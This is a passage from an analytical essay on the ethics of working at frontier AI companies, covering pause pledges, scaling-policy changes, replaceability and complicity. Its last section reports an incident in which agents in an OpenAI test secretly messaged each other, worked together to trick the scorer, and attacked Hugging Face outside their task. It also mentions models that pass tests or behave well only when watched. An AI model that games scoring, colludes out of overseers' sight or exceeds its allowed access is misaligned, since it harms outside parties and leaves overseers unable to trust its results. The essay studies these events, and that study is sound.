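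The last phrase refers to the idea that people who reason alike tend to make the same choice, so each can treat her own decision as a decision for the group. If hundreds of engineers at several companies thought this way, they might all quit together without an agreement. The employee did not believe meaningful groups elsewhere were reasoning like this, and compared the situation to playing against "defect-bot", a program in game theory that never cooperates.

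The employee clearly passes the test of publicity, but the condition is much harder to check, because "large fractions" could mean a tenth or a half. The early signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* included 330 people from OpenAI and 191 from Google, far more than one might have guessed in 2025. But the signatories weren't asked whether they would quit if others did, so nobody else can tell whether the employee's condition is closer to being met.

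On the third test, the employee spoke up inside the company, gave up little by doing so, and wanted to prepare for a later push for a moratorium. The comment looks sincere, since an employee who wanted only to look good would be unlikely to say that a competent civilisation would not allow their industry's present course. The employee doesn't break the rule they recommend by continuing to work, because the rule is a halt that would bind everyone. But the comment is a weak promise to stop. The employee could strengthen it by saying how many others would have to join them, for instance by promising to quit if a fifth of the research staff at two rival companies promised to do the same.

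Drake Thomas, who wrote the long note on the July letter, shows more clearly what an employee can give up without leaving. He works on Anthropic's pretraining team, which does the first and largest stage of training a new model. He has made a legally binding pledge to give half his shares to charity, the most Anthropic will match, and expects to donate most of the rest. This largely removes the suspicion that he works there for the money, but he lists pressures that the pledge doesn't remove, such as his social circle and the appeal of a stable, high-status job.

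Thomas has also described a publicly checkable development that might change his mind. In 2024 he wrote that if China were independently pushing for a strict global pause treaty because it feared extinction, he would have to reassess much of his view of the world. Writing about his own choice of job, he says he would like to have "Joseph Rotblat's virtue of noticing" when the original reasons for working on a project no longer hold. That is a good standard, but it was easier for Rotblat to meet, because he had a single reason for working on the bomb and could see when it disappeared. Thomas relies on a long list of considerations that may never all change at once.

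### What have the companies promised?

In March 2023, Anthropic said that it generally didn't publish its capabilities research, because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but initially kept it for safety research, and began to release it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Many people concluded that Anthropic would not push the frontier, although it doesn't seem to have published a promise in those words.

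A year later, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said it outperformed its rivals on most of the common tests. By 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was arguing that the company's example works best when it leads. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. That may be true, but leading the field is a very different aim from following it at a safe distance.

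In September 2023 the company published the first version of its responsible scaling policy, which tied each level of dangerous ability to a set of safeguards. It promised that if its models advanced faster than its safeguards, it would pause training until the safeguards caught up, regardless of what rivals did.

Anthropic then loosened the policy several times. In May 2025, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt noticed that the company had changed the security rules for the third level about a week before announcing that it had met them. The old rules required protection against any employee who tried to steal a model. The new rules made an exception for employees with access to the systems that process the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Anthropic called the change minor. Greenblatt wasn't sure it was, since outsiders don't know how many employees have this access. He objected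 to "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute".

In February 2026, in the third version of its policy, Anthropic dropped its central promise to stop training if its safeguards were not ready. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that it made little sense to bind the company alone while competitors were advancing rapidly. By Time's account, Anthropic now promised to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised regular public reports on risk.

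Kaplan's reason is the standard defence, and it may be a good one, but it would have been more convincing in 2023. Anthropic knew then that it had rivals, and it presented the policy as something it would follow anyway. A company that gains trust by making an unconditional promise, then adds a condition when the promise starts to constrain it, has at least misjudged what it could promise. People who took jobs there because of the original policy have a fair complaint.

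Four months later, Anthropic asked for a joint mechanism. In a post quoted by Semafor, it argued that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic included itself among the companies that should prepare to slow down. It also said that checking would be difficult because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Anthropic was asking for the ability to pause, though some news reports called this a demand for a pause. The request was consistent with dropping its promise to stop alone.

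In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any careful rival that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI has never publicly invoked this clause, and it alone decides whether a rival is careful enough. In 2023 Altman wrote that leading developers might need "at some point" to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they use for new models. A month later, the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, which Altman didn't sign, quoted him and replied that the point had come.

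By contrast, the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework says the company may relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. This policy reflects a fear of being left behind, and if every company adopted it, the least careful one could set the standard for all.

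More recently, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has asked for slowdowns before any agreement is in place. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as writing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported his warning alongside Coxon's resignation. His position gives the statement some authority, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to slowing down.

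In September 2025, the campaigner Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. He wanted Hassabis to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other leading companies agreed to stop too. The following January, a Bloomberg interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, and he said he thought so. This was close to what Trazzi had asked for, but his answer didn't include any terms that a rival could accept.

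| Who made the statement | What would happen | Condition | Who judges the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | It stops competing and helps a rival | A careful rival is close to AGI | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, 2023 | It pauses training | Its safeguards fall behind | Anthropic |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | He would probably support a pause | Every company and country joins | Outsiders could, with inspections |
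| Anthropic, February 2026 | It delays development | It leads and the risk is significant | Anthropic |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Anthropic stops | It no longer believes safe AI is possible | Anthropic |

The companies themselves judge whether almost all of these conditions have been met. Only Hassabis's depends on something outsiders could verify, and one uncooperative country could prevent it from ever being met. None of the statements comes close to an offer that would help a rival decide whether to halt, such as a promise to stop training models above a certain size for six months if two named competitors did the same and admitted inspectors.

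### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

In his second essay on pacing, Amodei rejects a halt and asks everyone, including Anthropic, to go more slowly. The charge of calling for a halt while building therefore doesn't fit the essay well, and the fair question is whether Anthropic is going more slowly.

It has started to. Amodei outlines a law with five parts: compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and powers to pace the frontier. He then describes what Anthropic is doing without waiting for the law. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports the main steps:

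- Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. It will wait longer if necessary.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using that model in research to make later ones more capable.
- It has paused model launches and begun working with embedded evaluators.

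Amodei says no safety or security incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project estimated how much time such measures gain. Lifland gives these middle values, all of them very uncertain:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
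| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks for the full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants in law | About 2 months, and 3.5 to 5 months |

On these figures, Anthropic gains roughly one day for every two or three weeks it delays pretraining. The rest of its research continues, and the delayed run can presumably use what the researchers discover. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The 14-day wait does better because it applies again to each new frontier model, though the estimate depends on Anthropic continuing a practice it has so far adopted only as an experiment. If rivals don't also wait, one of them may reach the dangerous capabilities first.

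A six-week delay can matter a lot in a commercial race and make almost no difference to when dangerous AI arrives. It is a reasonable sign that Anthropic is willing to make a sacrifice, but a poor way to postpone dangerous capabilities. However, Amodei said the six weeks were mainly for improving security and alignment. If Anthropic uses them to prevent thieves from copying the next model, the delay could be worth much more than three days.

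Critics who want more have welcomed the measures but don't think they are enough. Lifland supports the proposals on risk assessment, testing and evaluators, and calls the essay a step in the right direction. He would make the waiting period longer, but would still prefer a pause. Mowshowitz objects to the whole strategy. He argues that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its precautions, which he considers "woefully inadequate". He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but not always.

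Judged by the four tests, Anthropic does fairly well on effort. It publishes its proposals, and Amodei has promised substantial financial backing for an earlier legislative proposal on testing frontier models. It now makes some sacrifice too. It does worst on stating when it would stop. "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" depends on a change of mind that outsiders can't observe, in people who have strong reasons not to change their minds. Anthropic could also always find a reason to continue if it holds the belief that Coxon, a former employee, attributes to it in City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*: "They believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

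In June Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause, but in November its chief executive called pausing infeasible and undesirable. These positions are consistent if he means only that a pause would be a mistake now. He could clarify this by saying what test results or agreement with China would make him support a pause.

It is easier to check whether the six-week delay is real. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage to an online forum in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and one reader asked whether the pause was safetywashing, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and been about to spend its computing power on later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that a fake pause would be so brazen that someone would blow the whistle. The embedded evaluators could answer the question sooner by checking when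 Anthropic had planned to start the run and what its computers did during the delay.

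## Can it be right to help build a technology one considers dangerous?

If a researcher wants a joint halt, says so, and works at an AI company until one begins, she isn't a hypocrite, but her work may still bring a catastrophe closer. Philosophers were debating the ethics of similar jobs decades before AI companies existed.

### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams (1973), in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, imagined a chemist called George who has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to work to support the family, and their small children are suffering for it. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George is opposed to such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on whatever George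 does, and that if George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would probably do the research faster.

If only consequences matter, George should take the job, because his family gains and the weapons research goes a little more slowly. Williams thought this would seem obvious to a utilitarian, who judges actions by how much happiness they produce. A utilitarian holds people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, so if George refused, he would be responsible for what the more zealous man did in the job. Williams thought this left out the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does". Opposing these weapons may be one of the commitments George has built his life around. If he has to set it aside whenever other people's plans change which action has the best consequences, his actions no longer come from his own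 convictions. Williams called this an attack on his integrity, and concluded that the utilitarian answer was wrong in George's case.

Williams accepted that integrity can be outweighed. In his other example, a traveller called Jim can save 19 prisoners from a firing squad by shooting a twentieth himself, and Williams supposed that the utilitarian was probably right to say he should. An alignment researcher who believes her work makes human extinction less likely has far more at stake than Jim. But Jim can see the prisoners and knows what his shot will do, while she can only guess roughly at her small effect on a danger that may never arrive. She can hardly refuse on grounds of integrity alone when so much is at stake, but she also can't be confident that refusing would do any harm.

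Her position differs from George's in other ways too. He objects to the whole purpose of the laboratory, whereas many safety-focused researchers would like advanced AI to exist one day if someone could make it safe. He could do good there only by working slowly, while a safety researcher can do good by doing her job well. If her deepest commitment is to preventing a catastrophe, integrity may even be a reason to join. On the other hand, George badly needs the money and has no other offer, while she can probably find decent work elsewhere, including safety work at non-profits and government institutes. George also knows who would replace him, because Williams specifies this in the example, whereas she has to guess who would take her place.

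### "If I don't, someone else will"

Two years later, in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, Jonathan Glover (1975) examined the older chemist's argument as an excuse. Unlike Williams, Glover thought consequences should settle such questions, but he still found the excuse weak in most cases. He pointed out that if it always worked, it would also excuse hired killers and torturers, since somebody else can usually be found for those jobs too.

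Some people say their contribution is too small to matter. Glover answered with a story about 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch. On the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's meal. Before the second, the bandits begin to have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. There are 100 beans in each bowl, so the villagers go just as hungry, although no bandit has done any of them noticeable harm. Glover concluded that someone who contributes a hundredth of a harm has done a hundredth of it.

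An engineer among thousands should count her share in the same way. Suppose 2,000 engineers together raise the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, each engineer's equal share is 40,000 expected deaths. By the same calculation, a safety researcher who worked with 1,999 colleagues to lower the risk by one point would get credit for preventing 40,000 expected deaths.

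Others say that their taking the job makes no difference, because a substitute would do the same work. Glover replied that this overlooks side effects. A chemist who declines the weapons job can look for more useful research, which the other applicants may not care about. By refusing on principle, he may also make weapons research a little less respectable among his colleagues. If he accepts, he can still campaign against such research, but people may take him for a hypocrite. If he plans to delay the research by working slowly, he will have to deceive his employer constantly, and it is hard to be dishonest at work without becoming dishonest elsewhere.

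Small effects can also build on each other in what Glover called spirals. When fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it falls, so even fewer buy it. Something similar may happen among safety researchers, since each one who joins an AI company makes joining seem more normal to the next.

Glover admitted that side effects won't always justify refusing, for instance if the chemist is obscure, has a large family and can't find other work. In such a case he would not appeal to integrity as a reason to refuse. He admired people who live by a principle he took from Solzhenitsyn, that the lie may come into the world and even rule it, but not with my help. But he thought that their concern to keep their own hands clean may harm others. He also doubted that strong moral feelings are always a good guide, since an atheist who was brought up to go to church may still feel guilty about staying in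 bed on a Sunday.

### How much would a substitute change?

A person who takes a job does the work and also keeps out whoever would have done it instead. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2014) gives the example of a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If her replacement would have saved nine, her taking the job saves only one more life a week. Replaceability also reduces the harm a person does by taking a job. An engineer at a petrochemical company makes people worse off only if the company emits more carbon dioxide with her than it would with her replacement.

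MacAskill used this to argue that it can be better to take a well-paid but controversial job and give away much of the pay than to take a harmless job with a lower salary. He did not extend the argument to jobs such as contract killing. Someone who believes frontier AI has a one-in-ten chance of ending humanity may reasonably wonder whether a job developing it is the kind MacAskill defended or is closer to contract killing.

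The calculation for an AI company needs a few more terms. Let *a* be the share of the post that would stay empty if the researcher declined it. It is 0 if the company would fill the post fully without her and 1 if it would never fill it. Let *s* be the safety that a person in the post contributes and *k* the acceleration, both measured in the same unit, such as a change in the chance of catastrophe. The net effect of taking the post is

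[*s*(self) − (1 − *a*) × *s*(substitute)] − [*k*(self) − (1 − *a*) × *k*(substitute)].

The numbers in this table are illustrative:

| Post | *a* | Safety: self / substitute | Acceleration: self / substitute | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.4 | 10 / 4 | 6 / 8 | +6.4 |
| Capabilities | 0.4 | 1 / 0 | 10 / 10 | −3 |
| Capabilities, certain to be filled | 0 | 1 / 0 | 10 / 10 | +1 |

In the safety post, she adds 10 − 0.6 × 4 = 7.6 to safety and 6 − 0.6 × 8 = 1.2 to acceleration, so the net effect is +6.4. The table assumes that she chooses projects with less commercial use than her substitute would. In the capabilities post, she adds 1 to safety but 4 to acceleration, so the net effect is −3. If the company would certainly have filled that post, she adds nothing to acceleration, and her slight extra caution makes the result positive. This defence of capabilities work fails if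 more than a tenth of the work would have gone undone, because the result is negative when *a* is above 0.1.

There are good reasons to think that it would. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from a careers charity that MacAskill co-founded, notes that a job offer is some evidence that the company expects her to do better than the next candidate. High salaries and rapid hiring also suggest that these companies are short of talent. Even if *a* is 0, the advantage of +1 disappears if she is a tenth better at capabilities work than her substitute. The charity once gave the replaceability argument more weight, but it moved away from that position in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*. Its guide adds, and Williams would have agreed, that if she thinks the work is harmful overall, there is a strong common-sense case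 against doing it herself, even if it would get done anyway.

She can get a rough idea of *a* by asking how long similar posts stay open and whether the company would hire two good candidates if it found them. The substitute is harder to assess, since she will probably never know who it would have been. The value of her own safety work and how to weigh it against acceleration are the hardest to judge. It may take years to find out whether a line of research helps control more powerful systems, and experts disagree about how much harm a month of acceleration does. She is also likely to overestimate her own contribution. If her safety contribution in the first row were 5 instead of 10, the net effect would fall from 6.4 to 1.4.

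The formula compares taking the post with doing nothing, which is rarely the alternative. If she could do work worth 5 at an independent testing organisation, joining the company instead would add only 1.4. The person she displaces would also go elsewhere, perhaps to a non-profit or a capabilities team.

The formula also leaves out what she learns. One expert quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* thought a junior employee at an AI company probably does more good by building her skills than harm by advancing capabilities. That is plausible if she later uses the skills for safety, but good pay and promotions will give her reasons to stay where she is.

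### Taking part in a wrong

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to ask only what difference a person makes. Christopher Kutz, in a passage quoted in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer 2018), holds people accountable for a wrong they intentionally take part in, "independently of the actual difference I make". *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* illustrates this with the airmen who bombed Dresden. One airman more or less may not have changed the number of dead, but there would be something wrong with an airman who said he therefore didn't care what had happened.

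Two of Kutz's other examples are closer to AI research. In one, an engineer designs control modules and has reason to believe that his company also puts them in land mines. In the other, Miriam, who has pacifist leanings, works in a university laboratory funded by the US Defense Department. Her research has likely military uses, but she says "I only work in the lab". Kutz thinks both are complicit, because their work makes sense only as part of the larger project.

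Pauer-Studer agrees that such excuses fail but thinks Kutz relies too much on psychology, since some people can deceive themselves without strain. She asks instead whether the person's description of the job is coherent, given what the institution is for and how it works. By that test, "I only work on safety" is a poor defence if the job consists of getting models ready for release, and a better one if the researcher can delay or stop a release.

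Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, tie complicity more closely to causes. In *On complicity and compromise: a précis* (2017), they define it as a secondary contribution that causes, or could cause, a wrong that someone else commits. People who plan and carry out a wrong together are more than complicit, because each is fully responsible for it. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their book, gives a formula for how much blame an accomplice deserves:

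blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose).

Responsibility covers whether the contributor acts freely and knows what she is contributing to. Badness is how bad the main wrong is, and shared purpose is how far she wants what the wrongdoer wants. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but deserves no blame, because his responsibility is zero.

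An AI researcher can't use the teller's defence, since she usually knows the dangers and could work elsewhere. Shared purpose hardly counts against her, because nobody at the company is trying to cause a catastrophe. Her contribution is larger if she designs training runs than if she tests the finished model.

People disagree most about how bad the company's actions are. If it is wrong for a company to impose a risk of extinction on people who never agreed to it, its employees are complicit to some degree. But if a careful company is doing the best anyone can while its rivals race, it may be doing nothing wrong, and its employees would have nothing to be complicit in. The accusation of complicity can't replace the argument about rivals, because the strength of the accusation depends on who is right in that argument.

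Lepora and Goodin also allow that complicity can be wrong in itself and still be the right choice, if it is "the only way to achieve some greater good". They have in mind cases like aid workers who supply a warlord because people will otherwise starve. On this view, a safety researcher could justify her job without pretending that her company is blameless. But the "only way" condition is hard to meet when people outside the companies do some of the same research, and she should keep checking whether she still meets it.

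### Why Carlsmith joined Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, whose idea of capability restraint came up earlier, joined Anthropic in November 2025 after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has funded a lot of AI safety work. His job was to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. In a public explanation of the move, he gave a double-digit percentage chance that this kind of technology will destroy humanity's entire future. He thought that no one, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company try.

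He joined partly because he thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A frontier company is unusually well placed to do alignment research on the strongest models, publish evidence of dangerous behaviour, set a good example and argue for regulation, and he expected Anthropic to do more of this than most. A world without Anthropic seemed worse to him, even allowing for the company's part in the race, though he warned that a fair comparison must include what its staff would be doing instead. He was also wary of relying on the company to do good when this would seriously damage its business. Three months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind, so he was right to be wary. Its decision to delay its next model in November 2026 is some evidence against his concern.

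Carlsmith didn't think his choice to join Anthropic depended on the company being good for the world overall. Someone who joins a harmful institution should expect to strengthen whatever it does, but the good her own work does may outweigh that harm. He knew safety researchers at institutions he considered worse than Anthropic, and he thought they were right to be there. The same reasoning implies that a job at a good company can be harmful.

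He was also open about the risks to himself:

- **Speech.** Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there. He can write freely about anything else in his own name, though he keeps its press team informed. He expected informal pressure too, and said he would see it as a strong reason to leave if he could no longer write what he wanted.
- **Judgement.** People tend to absorb the views of those around them, and an AI company may be an echo chamber. He planned to stay in touch with people who disagree with Anthropic, but he did not promise never to move towards his colleagues' opinions.
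- **Incentives.** He might come to depend on his salary, or hold shares that would lose value if the company put safety first.

Carlsmith also worried that people would take his joining Anthropic as an endorsement of everything it does, and that the company already employed too many of the field's safety researchers. He conceded that his particular job might matter less than it seemed, because the greatest danger may come from models that don't follow the document, however well he writes it.

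His reasons justify his own job much better than they would justify most jobs at Anthropic. He was hired to shape how the model behaves, he had published his main views before he arrived, and he could earn a living elsewhere. Much of his argument would not apply to an engineer who makes pretraining more efficient, even one who agreed with him about the danger. The weakest part of the argument is the comparison between worlds with and without Anthropic, because nobody can check it and he was about to acquire a financial interest in the answer.

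### Does a careful company make its rivals more careful?

The main argument that Anthropic does more good than harm is the "race to the top", in which one company's good practices lead others to adopt them. Amodei says this works largely through recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect. He denies that "race to the top" means hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

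There is some evidence that AI companies copy each other's precautions. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy probably influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which set up similar policies within about a year. But companies may also copy each other in loosening precautions, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have since loosened their policies.

The usual reply to Amodei is that rivals copy Anthropic's products as well as its safety practices. A more capable Claude gives OpenAI and Google a reason to speed up, however carefully Anthropic trained it. Amodei admits this but believes Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall.

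In the earlier example, the risk starts at 20% and each year of safety research removes a tenth of what remains, so bringing dangerous systems forward by six months adds about one percentage point of risk. For the strategy to reduce risk overall, the precautions that Anthropic persuades others to adopt would have to lower it by more than one point. That is quite possible, but nobody has measured either effect, and the company's leaders are badly placed to do so impartially.

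The need to recruit also pushes companies towards precautions that appeal to applicants and require little sacrifice. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a better test, because the company could lose part of its lead. Amodei's argument will look much stronger if OpenAI and Google adopt something similar, but his critics will have the better case if those companies use the two weeks to catch up.

### When safety work helps the product

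Some critics advise people not to take any job at a frontier company, even on a safety team. They argue that managers will use the team's results to build and sell the next model, and will prefer to fund safety work that helps them do so. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give more of the kinds of answers people rate highly. Researchers developed it partly as an alignment method, but it also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. 80,000 Hours accepts that the technique arguably sped up the whole field.

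The critics also accuse safety teams of giving companies unearned credibility. Applicants, customers and politicians may trust a company more because respected researchers work there, even if its managers ignore what those researchers find. Safety work can also hide faults. When developers train a model until it stops failing their tests, it may have become safer or may only have learned to pass the tests. Both effects are forms of safetywashing, which can be unintentional.

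How far these criticisms apply depends on the kind of work:

| Work | How it can reduce the danger | How it can speed up development | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (studying what goes on inside a model) | May reveal hidden aims | May suggest more efficient designs | People may trust a partial picture |
| Evaluation | Can delay a release or warn outsiders | Developers may use the tests as targets | A weak test is easy to pass |
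| Product alignment | Reduces everyday harm | Makes models easier to sell | Good manners may hide deeper faults |
| Capabilities | Rarely does so directly | This is its purpose | Fewer mistakes may look like better intentions |

Evaluation is probably the easiest work to defend if the researcher can publish a bad result or hold up a release, but it is much harder to defend if managers decide who sees the results and launch the model anyway. Interpretability could help developers build stronger models, but it helps more directly with finding faults, and outsiders benefit too if the company publishes the research.

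Product alignment is the most doubtful kind of safety work. A company would pay for most of it even if nobody there feared a catastrophe, because customers want models that follow instructions. It can also accelerate development by making the product more attractive. If this raised the acceleration figure for the researcher in the first row of the earlier table from 6 to 12, her net effect would fall from 6.4 to 0.4. A safety-focused researcher adds more by working on faults that customers don't notice, such as a model's tendency to behave well only when someone is watching.

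80,000 Hours thinks a reasonable rule for capabilities work is not to take a job if one of its main effects is to speed up progress towards transformative AI, at least until someone knows how to make such AI safe. It allows exceptions, for instance if an unusually responsible company can keep a careless one from leading. The 2024 version of its guide also suggested that people who train larger models speed up progress most, while those who refine finished models or build applications do so less. Developers have since gained a lot from reinforcement learning after pretraining, so working on the later stages of training is no longer a way to avoid advancing the frontier.

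Some work on safety teams is useful, though the critics are right that a job on one isn't automatically good. Someone has to examine the strongest models before release, and outsiders have rarely had enough access to do it. If embedded evaluators get the access that Amodei has promised them, researchers could study unreleased models without working for the company that sells them, and would have one less reason to join it.

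Some people take a job at an AI company mainly so that they can raise the alarm one day. This is a weak reason for a junior recruit, who probably won't see the most worrying results. A whistleblower often gets only one chance, because managers may keep her away from sensitive work afterwards, so she needs evidence that outsiders will understand.

### Shares and motivated reasoning

Many applicants would like to take the job regardless of the ethical arguments, because the work is interesting, the colleagues are clever and the pay is very good. This doesn't make the arguments for taking it wrong, but an applicant should examine them more strictly than she would examine arguments for turning down the money.

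AI companies usually pay their staff partly in shares. When Carlsmith announced his move, a reader asked why he was willing to accept them, since people who help judge whether a model is safe shouldn't stand to lose a lot of money if they decide it isn't. Carlsmith agreed that the shares created a real conflict of interest. They can bias a person's judgement, he said, and what is best for a shareholder may also not be best for the world. He planned to accept the shares for now and reconsider once he knew the job better. He wanted to be able to give money away, and also mentioned his own security, his freedom to choose later work, and his family.

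Giving the shares away only partly removes the conflict of interest, because the size of the gift still depends on the share price. By one employee's account, Anthropic adds three dollars for every dollar of shares that early staff donate, up to half of their holding. An early employee who pledges shares worth $1 million can bring charities $4 million, and a decision that halved the share price would cut that to $2 million. If the charities work on AI safety, she may sincerely come to believe that a high share price is good for safety.

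Drake Thomas, who has pledged half of his shares, says he has hardly ever noticed them influencing him when he argues inside Anthropic for costly precautions. He may be right, but another reader pointed out that people are often unaware of what sways them. Thomas accepts that outsiders have no particular reason to believe him.

An employee who owns shares may be more persuasive inside the company when she asks for an expensive precaution, because she will lose money along with everyone else. Outside the company, her shares are more likely to harm her credibility, since many people already suspect that companies talk about extinction to impress investors.

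A company could avoid much of the problem by paying the people who judge its models in cash, at the same total value, because a salary doesn't rise and fall with each decision about a model, as shares can. Carlsmith discusses this option and contrasts it with expecting safety staff to accept much lower pay, which would make capabilities jobs more attractive. Some pressure would remain, because a large salary is also hard to give up. 80,000 Hours reports that this leads some employees to stay longer than they think they should.

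An applicant usually can't change how a company pays its staff, but she can write down her estimates of *s*, *k* and *a* before she hears what it will pay, and show them to someone who knows the field and owns no shares in the company.

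## When should a safety researcher refuse to go on, or leave?

A researcher's good reasons for joining an AI company can stop applying, as Rotblat's reasons for joining the atomic bomb project did. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, some people argued that this had happened to safety staff. Others thought the break-in showed why those staff should stay.

### What happened at Hugging Face?

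To test how well its models could exploit flaws in software, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, investigated with a member of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. An oversight in the test had made many of their tasks impossible, so they worked together on ways to trick the scoring program.

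About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, although they recognised that it was outside their task. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, and secondarily to steal answers. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. As far as METR knows, OpenAI never set up that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

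The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which are often unreliable, to read some 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report. The investigators did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its plans to fix them, or events before late June, although OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. So the report doesn't show whether safety staff warned managers or whether managers ignored them, which a researcher deciding whether to leave would most want to know.

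### Should safety staff leave so that failures become visible?

Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and feared it might be the last. A warning shot is a failure that alarms people without causing a catastrophe. In the online debate that followed, some people revived an old argument that safety staff prevent warning shots by fixing faults before the public sees them. If these staff left, they argued, there would be more embarrassing but survivable failures, and governments would become more willing to order a halt.

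One supporter of the argument thought commercial progress would have stopped if alignment researchers had refused to patch the faults of early chatbots. They pointed to Musk's AI company, which has few such researchers and whose chatbot once called itself "MechaHitler". But a company whose safety staff refused could probably have hired less scrupulous people instead. The public might also blame only the careless company for its failures, though the Chernobyl disaster damaged the reputation of careful nuclear operators too.

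The July attack is awkward for the argument because it happened at a company that employed alignment researchers. Even this very visible failure stopped OpenAI's most advanced training only briefly. Mowshowitz quotes a report that OpenAI had paused the training of its next model, Astra, for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold. But *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 28 August the company began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

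Suppose the chance of a useful warning shot is 50% if a safety team stays and 60% if it leaves, and that such a warning would lower the risk of extinction by five percentage points. Leaving then lowers the risk by half a point on average. If the team's work lowers it by more than that, the team should stay. This rough calculation leaves out the people who would be hurt by the extra failures if the team left. The head of a programme that trains safety researchers made this objection, warning that the next incident might kill someone. He acknowledged an interest in the answer, since many of his graduates work at AI companies.

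A member of OpenAI's alignment team replied that people who make things worse now to improve them later usually only make them worse. The researcher admitted to being biased, and advised colleagues to look for a job where they could measure the good they did within a year or so. The researcher added that safety staff at OpenAI did not feel powerless, but that outsiders should judge the company by what it did next.

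Another participant agreed that nobody should try to cause a warning shot, but proposed the narrower principle that it can be wrong to reduce a harm if doing so protects reckless people from the consequences of their recklessness. Someone can follow this principle without wanting any extra harm. For example, a researcher might refuse to help launch a model she thinks is unsafe, even if her help would make the launch slightly less dangerous.

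The principle works well when the consequences fall on the company, such as a delayed product or an angry customer, but badly when they fall on someone else. Hugging Face had not been reckless with OpenAI's agents, and a researcher who could have prevented the attack should have done so. She could still have refused to help hide the faults afterwards. Publishing a bad test result or letting outside investigators in can make a failure visible without anyone having to suffer its consequences.

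### Four ways to object

| Course | What it requires | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Staying and arguing inside | Managers who listen, or who can't easily do without her | Months of effort that outsiders never see |
| Staying and speaking publicly | An employer that tolerates it | Losing influence at work while still helping to build the models |
| Leaving with public reasons | Savings, freedom to speak and a clear complaint | A few days of attention, then no access |
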